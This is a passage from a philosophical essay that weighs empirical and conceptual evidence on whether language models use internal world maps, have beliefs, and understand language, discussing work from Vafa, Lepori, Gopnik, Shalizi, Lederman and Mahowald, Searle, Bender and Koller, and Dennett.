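Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up much better for the other two networks, which were trained on shortest routes and slightly varied shortest routes. In these, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections, respectively, with the same reliability, and the networks almost never coped with frequent detours. Both had a working goal compass, so they could head in the right direction without a good map of the streets. The training objective also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers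 Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks on the random routes to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn, and the maps it reconstructed from their routes were visibly closer to the real street map of Manhattan.

The network trained on random routes is probably the clearest case of a trained predictor that steers by a map in Ramsey's sense. It has a map, an estimate of its location and a representation of where it should go, and changing any of these changes its turns accordingly. The destination comes from the prompt, much as a taxi driver's comes from the passenger.

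### Orbits without gravity

A network can use a map for one task and fail to use it for another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary motion. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. The simulation followed Newton's laws, so they tested whether the network had learned anything like them.

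They gave it further training to predict the force between each planet and its sun. According to Newton, this force is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When Vafa and colleagues gave a predictor the true masses, velocities and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law.

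This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a grasp of the underlying laws, but it doesn't show that the network had no map. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' orbits very accurately without Newton's law of gravity. He could have passed the first test and failed the second, but he clearly understood something about the planets.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they trained Othello networks to reconstruct the board. The networks often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. This result is compatible with the earlier experiments on Othello-GPT, since a network can use a map to predict moves without using it to learn a new task. But it suggests that training on prediction favours the details that matter for the next token, much as a railway map shows the connections but distorts the distances.

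### Evidence from larger models

Most of these networks are small and trained on only one subject, so researchers can compare their maps with a known world. General language models are harder to test, but some also use the maps that researchers find. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested models, including the seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, on tracking positions and directions. Replacing the activations for one position with those for another moved the answers towards the path that the new position implied. Removing the most important spatial features cut accuracy by 29 per cent on questions about orientation and by 14.5 per cent on following a series of movements. Removing non-spatial features made almost no difference.

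Goldstein and Levinstein cite two 2025 studies that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, gets from a prompt to an answer. When it wrote rhyming verse, features for possible rhyme words became active before it wrote the line that would end with one of them. It also answered some questions by combining facts it had stored separately. These results show one part of a model's calculation depending on what another part represents, though they don't show a map of places.

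The strongest recent evidence against flexible use comes from *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model could use a map it had just built. The researchers assigned an arbitrary word to each position in a grid of 16 or 25, then showed the model the words along a random walk through the grid. The model never saw the grid, but it could work out which words were neighbours. In open models such as Google's Gemma 3, the activations came to mirror the layout, with those for neighbouring words becoming more alike.

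Lepori and colleagues then gave these models pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked them to apply it to a new word. The models got about 40 per cent right on the smaller grid and did worse on most other versions of the task. When the prompt gave the coordinates of each word, some models scored above 75 per cent. So they could often learn the rule, but they made little use of the map in their own activations, and Lepori and colleagues call such a map inert.

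Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. Because the researchers couldn't inspect the models' activations, it is unclear how much of the failure came from building a poor map and how much from not using a good one. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) adapts the task and reports that showing models a few examples can get them to use such maps.

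Wu distinguishes between using a map and making one. A model may be good at using maps it acquired over months of training but poor at using one it has to draw during a conversation. People have similar trouble. Most people can find their way around their home town but would struggle to reconstruct a grid from a list of 1,500 words. A person could draw the grid with a pencil, though, and a language model can do something similar by writing out its reasoning, yet GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 still failed on grids.

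### Representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide this into whether the models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. A system with such representations but no stable dispositions would have maps but wouldn't reliably use them to pursue any goal.

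They answer the question about representations by collecting conditions from the leading philosophical theories and checking each against the experiments:

- The internal states carry information about the world. Successful probes are evidence for this.
- The states cause behaviour. Interventions such as those on Othello-GPT are evidence for this.
- The states support patterns of reasoning that make sense to people. The evidence includes GPT-4's judgements about whether an object counts as a mop, which depended on its structure, its purpose and how someone used it in much the same way as people's judgements do.
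- The structure of the states mirrors the structure of what they represent. For example, after seeing numerical codes for shades of red, GPT-3 could predict the codes for shades of blue, although it had been trained only on text.
- The states come from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process, since it keeps the changes that improve predictions.

They conclude that language models satisfy all five conditions. The evidence that the representations cause behaviour is stronger than the evidence that models reason sensibly with them, because the judgements about mops come only from GPT-4's answers. A critic could say that meeting a condition in Othello doesn't show that a chatbot meets it for everything it discusses, but the critic would then be disputing how much a model represents, not whether it can represent anything.

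Goldstein and Levinstein find representations in a model's activations, which change with every text it processes. This supports the claim that a model contains representations. Defenders of the type-error argument might welcome it as support for step 1, but that step is the stronger claim that the whole trained model is a representation.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act. They consider two traditions in the philosophy of mind. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them best explains its behaviour. According to representationalism, it must have internal states that represent the world and play the right part in producing its actions. On both views, a chatbot's outputs would have to be stable enough for goals to explain them. If a chatbot argues for one plan today and the opposite plan tomorrow because someone reworded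 the question, it is hard to say what goal it has. They think the way language models play games suggests real plans but is not decisive evidence of them.

The taxi network suggests that this standard is higher than Ramsey's remark requires. It steers by its map towards whatever destination is in the prompt, although it has no lasting desire to get anywhere. That may not be enough for a full psychology of beliefs and desires, but step 2 of the type-error argument is only about understanding, which doesn't seem to require goals.

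### What this evidence does to step 2

The type-error argument works only if step 2 means that no representation can also use representations. The experiments are hard to reconcile with this if "using" a map means that a system's behaviour depends on the map in the way its contents would lead one to expect. Othello-GPT and the taxi network both use their maps in this sense. If the defender counts them as representations, step 2 is false on this reading, and if the defender doesn't, because they do more than represent, the argument doesn't apply to them.

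Some cells in a rat's brain become active only when the rat is in a particular place. They influence its movements through other cells, and no single cell understands the maze. A defender of the type-error argument might say that nothing in a language model really uses a map, because one layer of numbers merely affects the next, but that reasoning would imply that rats don't use their maps either. If it were right, Richens and colleagues' theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain world models would also apply to agents that never use one.

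A better reply is that using a map in this sense isn't enough for understanding. Google Maps uses its map too, and many people would deny that it understands anything. Perhaps understanding requires a system to use the same map for many purposes, notice when the map is wrong and combine it with others. This standard is reasonable, and the evidence on whether language models meet it is mixed. Some internal maps fail on new tasks, and some seem to have no effect. Even so, this reply turns step 2 into a claim about how well models use their maps, and better training might change how well they do so.

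The two kinds of taxi network had the same design, number of weights and task, but they ended up with very different maps because one learned from random routes and the other from slightly varied shortest routes. If networks were the kind of thing that can't use a map, the choice of routes shouldn't have mattered.

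## The comparison with libraries and the problem of new names

Even if a model uses its own internal maps to guide its behavior, everything in those maps may still come from people. The most developed version of the type-error argument starts from this point and compares language models with libraries instead of atlases. Nobody thinks that a library knows what is in its books or that libraries are trivial, so the comparison offers an account of what language models are as well as what they are not.

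### Gopnik's wrong categories

In a July 2022 *Wall Street Journal* essay, Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, likened asking whether GPT-3 is intelligent to asking whether the University of California's library is. As Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes her, such models are "neither truly intelligent agents nor deceptively dumb", and "intelligence and agency are the wrong categories for understanding them". She calls both models and libraries cultural technologies, like writing, print and internet search, because they help one group of people pass information to another.

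Gopnik avoids a common inconsistency by holding that these models are the wrong kind of thing to be either intelligent or stupid. But her essay also reports a test on which GPT-3 did very badly. Four-year-olds saw on-screen machines that lit up for some combinations of virtual blocks, and after a few trials they worked out how to make each machine light up. Language models received a written description of every event the children had seen, followed by the same questions. Gopnik concluded that a truly intelligent computer would have to learn about the world like a child as well as talk about it like an adult.

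Nobody would give a library this test. Gopnik's view therefore combines a claim about what kind of thing a model is with a claim about what models can't yet do. Her evidence supports only the claim about ability.

### Teapots, wigs and cucumbers

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik developed the claim about ability in a 2023 paper whose title refers to what children can do that models "cannot (yet)". They argued that culture needs both imitation, which spreads what people already know, and innovation, which adds to it. To test for innovation, they asked people and models to choose a substitute for a missing tool. For example, to draw a circle without a compass, they could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The teapot works because its round bottom can be traced, although the ruler is more closely associated with compasses.

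GPT-4 did about as well as people when asked which object goes best with the usual tool (83.3 per cent against 84.9). When asked which object would do the job, adults scored 95.7 per cent, children 85.2, GPT-4 75.9 and GPT-3.5 58.9. Yiu and her colleagues suggested that learning from text may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that GPT-4 was closer to the children than the children were to the adults, yet nobody concludes that children can't innovate. They wrote 20 new problems, each with two tempting wrong answers. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4o to assess every object before choosing, it scored 85 per cent, less than a point below the average for 100 people. In a second experiment, it scored 86.0 per cent and people 88.2. With nine options, and without the instruction to assess each one, GPT-4o fell to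 71.0 per cent and people to 79.1.

Asked how to sweep a floor without a broom, GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, writing that a wig is not a cleaning tool. GPT-4o chose it in all ten attempts and explained that the strands could work like bristles. Both models did very poorly when asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, a problem that 80 per cent of people solved by picking a ruler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to learn that a ruler can cut soft food without ever having handled one.

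By 2024, when GPT-4o came out, the tool test no longer supported a sharp divide between models and people. The cucumber example fits Gopnik's view better, although not knowing what a ruler can cut is hardly a difference in kind. Multiple-choice questions also don't test what matters most to her about children's learning, which is that they decide for themselves what to try next. A model could match people on every question about tools and still be poor at choosing what to try.

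### Markets and bureaucracies

Libraries are a weak comparison in one respect, because a language model writes text that nobody gave it, while a library only hands back the books it was given. To address this, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) adds markets, bureaucracies and elections to the comparison. A market price compresses a huge amount of information about who has what and who wants it. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can start using less of it without knowing that a harvest failed abroad. The price is a lossy summary, like a blurry JPEG, but still useful. Many traders produce it together, and nobody thinks the market understands the information that the price summarises.

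This makes the argument much better, because it shows that a system can turn what people know into something new without being intelligent. Farrell and colleagues apply the argument to a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. In their view, this person is really dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's outputs.

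But traders are thinking while a market runs, and without them there would be no prices. The people who wrote the old application letters do nothing when a model drafts a new one. If the job didn't exist when they were writing, their letters explain where the model got its material but not how it fitted the material to the job. A defender of the type-error argument needs to show that this fitting isn't thinking. The comparison with a market doesn't show this, because in a market people do the fitting.

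Farrell and colleagues also write that large models "have no conception of truth and falsity", and they blame this for the models' made-up answers. But such answers show only that a model doesn't reliably give true ones. In the test that Andreas described, the same model gave many more true answers when the prompt attributed them to a careful professor. It must have contained some information that separated true answers from popular mistakes, even if it didn't use that information by default.

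Farrell and colleagues are more specific about what people can do that large models can't. People perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues say that making large models bigger won't produce these abilities, but that there is "no reason, in principle" why an artificial system couldn't have them one day, since human brains do.

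With this concession, their claim is weaker than the charge of a strict type error, which would rule out intelligence in principle, just as the number two can't be green. They are instead predicting that one way of building AI won't produce intelligent agents, however far developers scale it up. The prediction may be right, but it depends on what counts as the same way of building AI. Farrell and colleagues contrast large models with "more agentive" systems such as robots. Developers now train language models on whether their code runs, and when a program crashes, the model is trained on a fact about the world that no author wrote down. Such a model is no longer purely a summary of what people have written, though its contact with the world is much narrower than a child's.

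### Card catalogues and stored intellect

Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, puts the case more bluntly than the article he wrote with Farrell, Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. Shalizi, a statistician, describes a language model as an estimate of how likely every possible text is. A prompt narrows this down to the texts that begin in a certain way, and the reply is a sample from

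P(continuation | prompt)

The model can answer prompts that never occurred in its training data because it treats different-looking contexts as similar. On this account, telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that follows a description of an agent. Shalizi denies that these models have beliefs, desires or intentions, or even the kind of goal a thermostat has. He thinks worrying about uncontrollable language models makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

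The formula doesn't support all of this, because an agent's policy has the same form. A person's next remark has some probability given everything that has happened to them, and they may still believe what they say. The point about thermostats is also doubtful for models that work in a loop. A thermostat has a goal in the sense that it turns the heating on when the temperature drops and keeps it on until the room is warm again. A coding model that runs its tests, finds a failure and edits the program until the tests pass does something similar. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that training on human feedback aims at something other than matching the original text, but his description mainly fits models that haven't had such training.

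Shalizi's more interesting suggestion draws on the distinction the historian Jacques Barzun made in 1959 between intelligence and intellect. Intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them, while intellect is what they leave behind in shared form, such as methods, conventions and chains of reasoning that others can use without having to invent them. It took intelligence to create the alphabet, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it, while Charlemagne, who was certainly intelligent, never did. Shalizi thinks that language models offer stored intellect rather than intelligence. This explains how a model can write a competent legal letter without being clever. It is a weaker explanation of the new theorems that AI has proved, because proving them still requires adapting stored methods to problems they don't quite fit.

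In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell compares this view with rival ones. Gopnik's side stresses that culture is valuable because people tested it against the world, and that models have only the culture. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby treats language as a system whose main properties don't depend on the world it describes, so he doesn't see a model's lack of contact with the world as a defect. Others focus on how people react to models. Human brains are quick to detect agents, even in clouds and thunder, and a machine that talks sets off the same response. This would explain why people might take models for agents even if they weren't, but it can't show that they aren't. Farrell deliberately leaves open which view is right and asks which is useful for which questions.

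*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) comes closest to the language of the type-error argument. Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to believe that large models are on their way to becoming agents with motives of their own. Their objection is about motivation rather than intelligence. They describe models, prices and censuses as coarse-grainings, simplified pictures that leave out most of the detail, but they describe the rough sense of rank that macaques use to decide whether to fight in the same way. If macaques and statisticians rely on coarse-grainings too, then the fact that a system contains one is not evidence that it is more like a census than like a macaque.

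A human librarian also passes information from one group of people to another. So even if language models are cultural technologies, they could also be something more, and the comparison with libraries doesn't rule this out without a further argument.

### How new sentences can mean something

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald supply an argument on Gopnik's behalf and then attack it. They use the name "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and they note that the part about beliefs goes beyond what Gopnik had said.

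If bibliotechnism is true, a model's output can have only derived meaning, which is meaning that a sign has because of someone's thoughts. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence is about Shakespeare because of what the biographer has in mind. Every printed copy is about him too, because it descends from what the biographer wrote. This is true even of copies made by accident, as when the wind blows a page into a faulty photocopier.

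Most of what a language model writes is not copied, so bibliotechnists have to explain how a new sentence could inherit its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald start with a program that picks single words at random from human writing. Each word it prints is a copy and keeps its meaning. But if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because it would be a fluke, like sand blown into the shape of letters.

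Next, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that swaps the names in a human sentence for others. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". That is false and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it clearly means something. Its words are copies, and the program reliably preserves the original sentence's structure. As a rough test of whether a program passes on a feature of its input in this way, they suggest asking whether it would reliably produce output with the feature from input that has it, and output without the feature from input that lacks it.

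For language models, they settle on intelligibility as the feature that matters, meaning that someone could understand the sentence by the conventions of English. They first consider grammar, but preserving it isn't enough, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Language models seem to pass the intelligibility test, because they nearly always write intelligible text and would write gibberish if developers trained them on gibberish. A model's new sentences can therefore mean something even if the model has no thoughts.

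This explanation of why a model's answers make sense helps the type-error argument, because we can no longer infer that a model understands what it writes just because the writing makes sense. But a false sentence such as "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is as intelligible as one with the correct date, so the explanation doesn't account for why so many of a model's answers are right.

### Marion Starlight

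Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem that they think bibliotechnism can't easily solve. They told ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name without revealing who it was. It wrote about Marion Starlight, who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction.

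Marion Starlight is evidently Maximilien Robespierre. If nobody had ever called Robespierre by that name, ChatGPT can't have copied the reference from its training text as a photocopier would. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. This is harder still for the bibliotechnist to explain, because neither the names nor the things they refer to existed before. Lederman and Mahowald infer from earlier experiments that models of the time could do this.

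According to a standard theory from the philosopher Saul Kripke, a new name gets its reference from an intention. Someone has to intend to use "Marion Starlight" for a particular person. If ChatGPT has such an intention, there is no puzzle, but bibliotechnists deny that it has any.

The description barely singles out Robespierre, since Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon were also born in the eighteenth century, served on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. This is a problem for a bibliotechnist, who might say that the name "Starlight" refers to Robespierre because the words of the description have derived meaning and together pick him out. Something else has to make "Starlight" refer to Robespierre and not to one of the others, and it may well be something inside the model. Researchers could look for it by replacing the model's internal representation of Robespierre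 with that of Saint-Just while it writes, and checking whether the clues change to match. They might also find that the model hadn't settled on anyone and was writing clues that fitted several people, in which case there would be much less reason to think that the name refers.

### Where people might supply the reference

Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might give the new name its reference.

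Lederman and Mahowald first consider the feedback from people who rate a model's outputs during training. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have argued that this feedback ties a model's words to the world. But base models write apparently meaningful text without it, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that these models could invent names well enough too.

The model's creators might also be what gives a new name its reference. A very precise thermometer can display a temperature nobody has ever thought about, and the number refers to that temperature because the maker intended the display to work that way. But suppose one team builds a language model as a chatbot, and another team builds an identical model only to measure how probable sentences are. If the creators' intentions supplied the reference, "Marion Starlight" in the same story would refer to Robespierre when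 the chatbot produced it and to nobody when the other model did, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd.

One possible objection is that the user supplies the reference by intending the new name to stand for whoever the text describes. Lederman and Mahowald reply by imagining a machine that feeds random prompts to a model and by chance produces their prompt. No user intends anything in this case, but they judge that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre.

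They consider readers the most promising option. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold, roughly, that a text means whatever interpretation would give its readers the most knowledge. This correctly implies that random marks in the sand mean nothing, since nobody can learn from them. But a frog could evolve to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like the English word "rain". People could learn about the weather from the frog even though it wouldn't be speaking English.

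Each of these objections removes only one source of human intention. With the random prompt, for example, the model's creators still meant it to produce readable English. A bibliotechnist could say that any one source is enough, and that the source can differ from case to case. To refute this, Lederman and Mahowald would need a case with no relevant intentions, such as a base model that nobody built to communicate, given a random prompt, with no readers. It is much less obvious that a name in that model's output would refer to anyone.

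The objection about creators also has critics. The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, which quotes GPT-5 at length, argues that a chatbot's words can refer because its designers built it to produce true and relevant sentences. Its example is a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and a bank. An automatic message to "Samuel" is about only one of them, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either. On this view, it isn't odd for one model's words to refer while an identical model's words don't. If a sculptor put the workings of a thermometer into an artwork because the changing digits looked nice, the digits arguably wouldn't report the temperature, even though those on an identical thermometer next to it did.

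The same essay rejects the simpler proposal in Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that language models pick up names from their training text much as people, on Kripke's theory, pick them up from other speakers. On that theory, people can refer to Einstein while knowing almost nothing true about him, because they got the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. The essay objects that a model processes its training text only as data about which words follow which. But a photocopier processes a page only as patterns of light and dark, and the names on its copies still refer. Koch's proposal is limited instead by its reliance on earlier uses, which can explain how "Einstein" refers but not how a name that nobody has used before does.

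Finally, a bibliotechnist can deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this view, because it lets the rest of a model's text keep its derived meaning. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* goes further and denies that a model's outputs have meaning. Both views have the awkward consequence that someone who reads the story and exclaims "That's Robespierre!" has solved a riddle that wasn't about Robespierre.

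### Beliefs as good explanations

Lederman and Mahowald think that the invented name is some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They rely on interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed. On this view, a system has such states if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, whatever its internal workings or experience.

They judge an explanation by how accurate it is, how wide a range of situations it covers and how easy it is to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy but predicts almost nothing. Saying that a friend bought coffee because she wanted some predicts that she won't want more after three cups and may want some tomorrow. Physics could in principle predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation. An explanation that people find natural can still fail this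 standard. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, might fool someone for an hour, but treating it as a table of stock responses predicts its mistakes better than treating it as a thinker.

Suppose someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model answers that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of this answer would involve billions of weights. A much simpler explanation is that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has some general beliefs about such people. If the model then makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing beliefs to it can still be useful, because this predicts that the model will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about Lu kept contradicting each other, the beliefs would no longer explain them, and if this happened on every subject, interpretationists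 would conclude that the model had no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident than Lederman and Mahowald largely because they doubt that models are stable enough.

The conclusion depends on giving interpretationism some chance of being true. Someone who is certain that beliefs require consciousness, or a living body, can accept that it is useful to talk about the model's beliefs and treat this as a convenient fiction. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald say that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that models have beliefs. The reasoning is

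P(beliefs) = P(int.) × P(beliefs | int.) + P(not int.) × P(beliefs | not int.)

where "int." stands for interpretationism. Suppose a reader thinks that interpretationism has a 30 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, the invented name raises the chance that models have beliefs from 50 to 80 per cent, and if it is false, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Overall, the chance rises from 22 to 31 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how modest the conclusion can be. A reader who gives interpretationism no chance at all wouldn't move.

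Markets are a difficult case for both sides. Saying that the market expects a cut in interest rates is often accurate and always easier than describing every trade. Farrell and Shalizi hold that markets have nothing that anyone could reasonably call intentions, and that talk of what they want is a figure of speech. An interpretationist can agree only if such talk predicts too little. That is plausible, since the market's supposed beliefs are mostly about prices and don't help us predict any answer about Lu. The same reply separates language models from markets, because what a model seems to believe about Lu bears on its answers to a very wide range of questions.

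If interpretationism is even possibly true, the comparison with libraries can't show that language models are the wrong kind of thing to have beliefs. On this view, a library has no beliefs because it does nothing that beliefs would help to explain, and whether a language model is like a library in this respect depends on how the model behaves. But Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that models are intelligent. They point out that rabbits and spiders may have beliefs, and that "few fear superintelligent sardines". They are also open to the idea that models don't understand language, since a photocopier produces meaningful sentences about Shakespeare without understanding them.

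## Borrowed meaning and simulated thought

A contour line means a slope only because mapmakers and walkers use it that way. In step 2, proponents of the type-error argument generalise from cases like this. They hold that a representation means something only to its users, so only its users can understand what it represents. They often support this step with a second idea, that a model of a thing isn't the thing. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, so perhaps a simulated thinker doesn't think. The American philosopher John Searle presented both ideas in one article, and people still argue about them largely in his terms.

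### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People infer that he didn't eat it, though this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could draw such conclusions too, using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers held that it literally understood the stories.

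The objection is a thought experiment:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes.
2. He receives a third batch, and further rules tell him which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the second batch a story, the third batch questions and his symbols answers.
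3. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's.
4. He has now done everything that a computer running the program would do, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
5. So running a program isn't enough for understanding, however good the program is.

He understands the stories he gets in English because he knows what the words mean. He concludes that a computer has rules for handling symbols but no grasp of what they stand for. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", it prints "4" without any idea that "4" means four. As with an atlas, any meaning in the exchange is in the minds of the people who write and use the program.

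The Chinese room supports less of the type-error argument than it seems to. Searle accepts that machines can think, because brains are machines, and even that digital computers can, because brains also run programs under some description. He denies only that anything thinks simply because it runs the right program. This is the weaker reading of step 2, on which being a representation isn't enough for understanding, but a computer might still understand for some other reason. He adds that understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and that stones and water pipes lack, but he says whether a different chemistry could provide them is an empirical question. Getting from the Chinese room to step 3 would require evidence that computer chips lack whatever produces understanding in brains.

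### Whether the whole system understands

The most common reply is that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of this, do the work in his head and leave the room. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, Searle argues, and neither would the system, since it would now be a part of him. He also thinks the reply would credit too many things with understanding, since a stomach processes information under some description and nobody thinks it understands anything.

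Searle's inference that no part of the man understands Chinese because the man doesn't is doubtful. A person's visual system works out distances by comparing the images from the two eyes, though the person may be unable to follow the geometry. If someone asked the man in English about the hamburger story, he would say he had never heard of it. If they asked in Chinese, he would write out a correct answer. It is not obvious why only the English reply should count as evidence of what is going on inside him. Searle accuses his opponents of assuming that the system understands, but he assumes that it doesn't when he says the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another.

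The stomach example is a weaker objection. People could label the stomach's contents as Chinese symbols, but they would have to change the labels after every meal to get sensible answers about hamburgers. The room's rules produce sensible answers under one fixed reading, the ordinary reading of Chinese.

The example also makes the program look like something a person could carry in their head. A language model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one operation per second, the man would need more than 4,000 years to produce one token. This is a good reason to distrust confident judgements about what such a man would understand, though it doesn't refute the thought experiment.

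Another reply puts the program inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that the man in the room would only receive more symbols, some of them from the camera, and send out others that move the limbs. This answer again assumes that if the man doesn't understand, the whole robot doesn't either. But Searle is right that anyone who considers the camera necessary has conceded that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding without some connection to the world.

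### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), ask whether a system could learn meaning if it never had such a connection. They call anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds, its form. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation M between the set of expressions, E, and the set of communicative intents, I, such as wanting someone to open a window. M contains the pairs that go together, and understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. A model that learns only by predicting text sees many expressions but no intents, so the paper argues that it can't learn which intents go with which expressions.

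They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say this on similar occasions. A may accept that reply. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what any of these words refer to, so it can't help.

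Searle assumes the program answers perfectly but denies that it understands its answers. Bender and Koller instead predict that a system that has learned only from form will eventually give bad answers, so their claim can be tested. When they gave GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, a plea for help from someone being chased by a bear, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give much more sensible advice.

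This isn't a clean refutation, because the prediction covers only systems trained purely to predict text, and developers have also trained chatbots on ratings, on whether their code runs and often on images. But the bear scene shows mainly that the octopus lacks information, since it has read only two people's chat. If the cable had carried the contents of a public library, the octopus might have known what to do about a bear, as a person who has only read about bears can. Even then, it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, which is better evidence that its grasp of the word is incomplete.

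Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) sharpen the worry in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* by imagining a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If everything else stayed the same, a model trained on this community's text would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, and would write the same things. The weights therefore could not determine which language the model's words belonged to.

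If "coconut" simply meant bear, the rest of the text would be different too, because people don't pick bears from palm trees. But Putnam showed in 1981 that one can reinterpret all the words of a language at once so that they refer to different things and every sentence keeps its truth value. No amount of text can rule out these reinterpretations, but no amount of human conversation can either, so something besides the pattern of words must connect people's words to things. The important question is whether a model could have such a connection too.

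### Dennett's vending machine

On the traditional view, signs have only derived meaning, which they get from people's thoughts. The thoughts themselves have original meaning, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, uses the example of a drinks machine to attack this distinction.

A vending machine that accepts American quarters enters a certain physical state when one drops in, and its owners treat that state as meaning "quarter here now". A metal slug of the right size and weight can cause the same state, which the owners call a mistake. Someone then moves the machine to Panama. Standard vending machines can't distinguish the Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The same state now means "quarter-balboa here now", and an American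 quarter counts as a slug. The meaning has changed without any change inside the machine, because the state means whatever the owners use it to detect.

Most philosophers accept that a vending machine's states have only derived meaning. Dennett then imagines someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until 2401 and builds a giant robot to protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, learn from its errors and form alliances with other robots. It may take up century-long projects, and another robot may even persuade it to abandon the sleeper. If artefacts can have only derived meaning, none of this is real planning or deciding, because all the robot's purposes come from the sleeper. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes humans similarly, as machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. By the same reasoning, human thoughts would have only derived meaning too.

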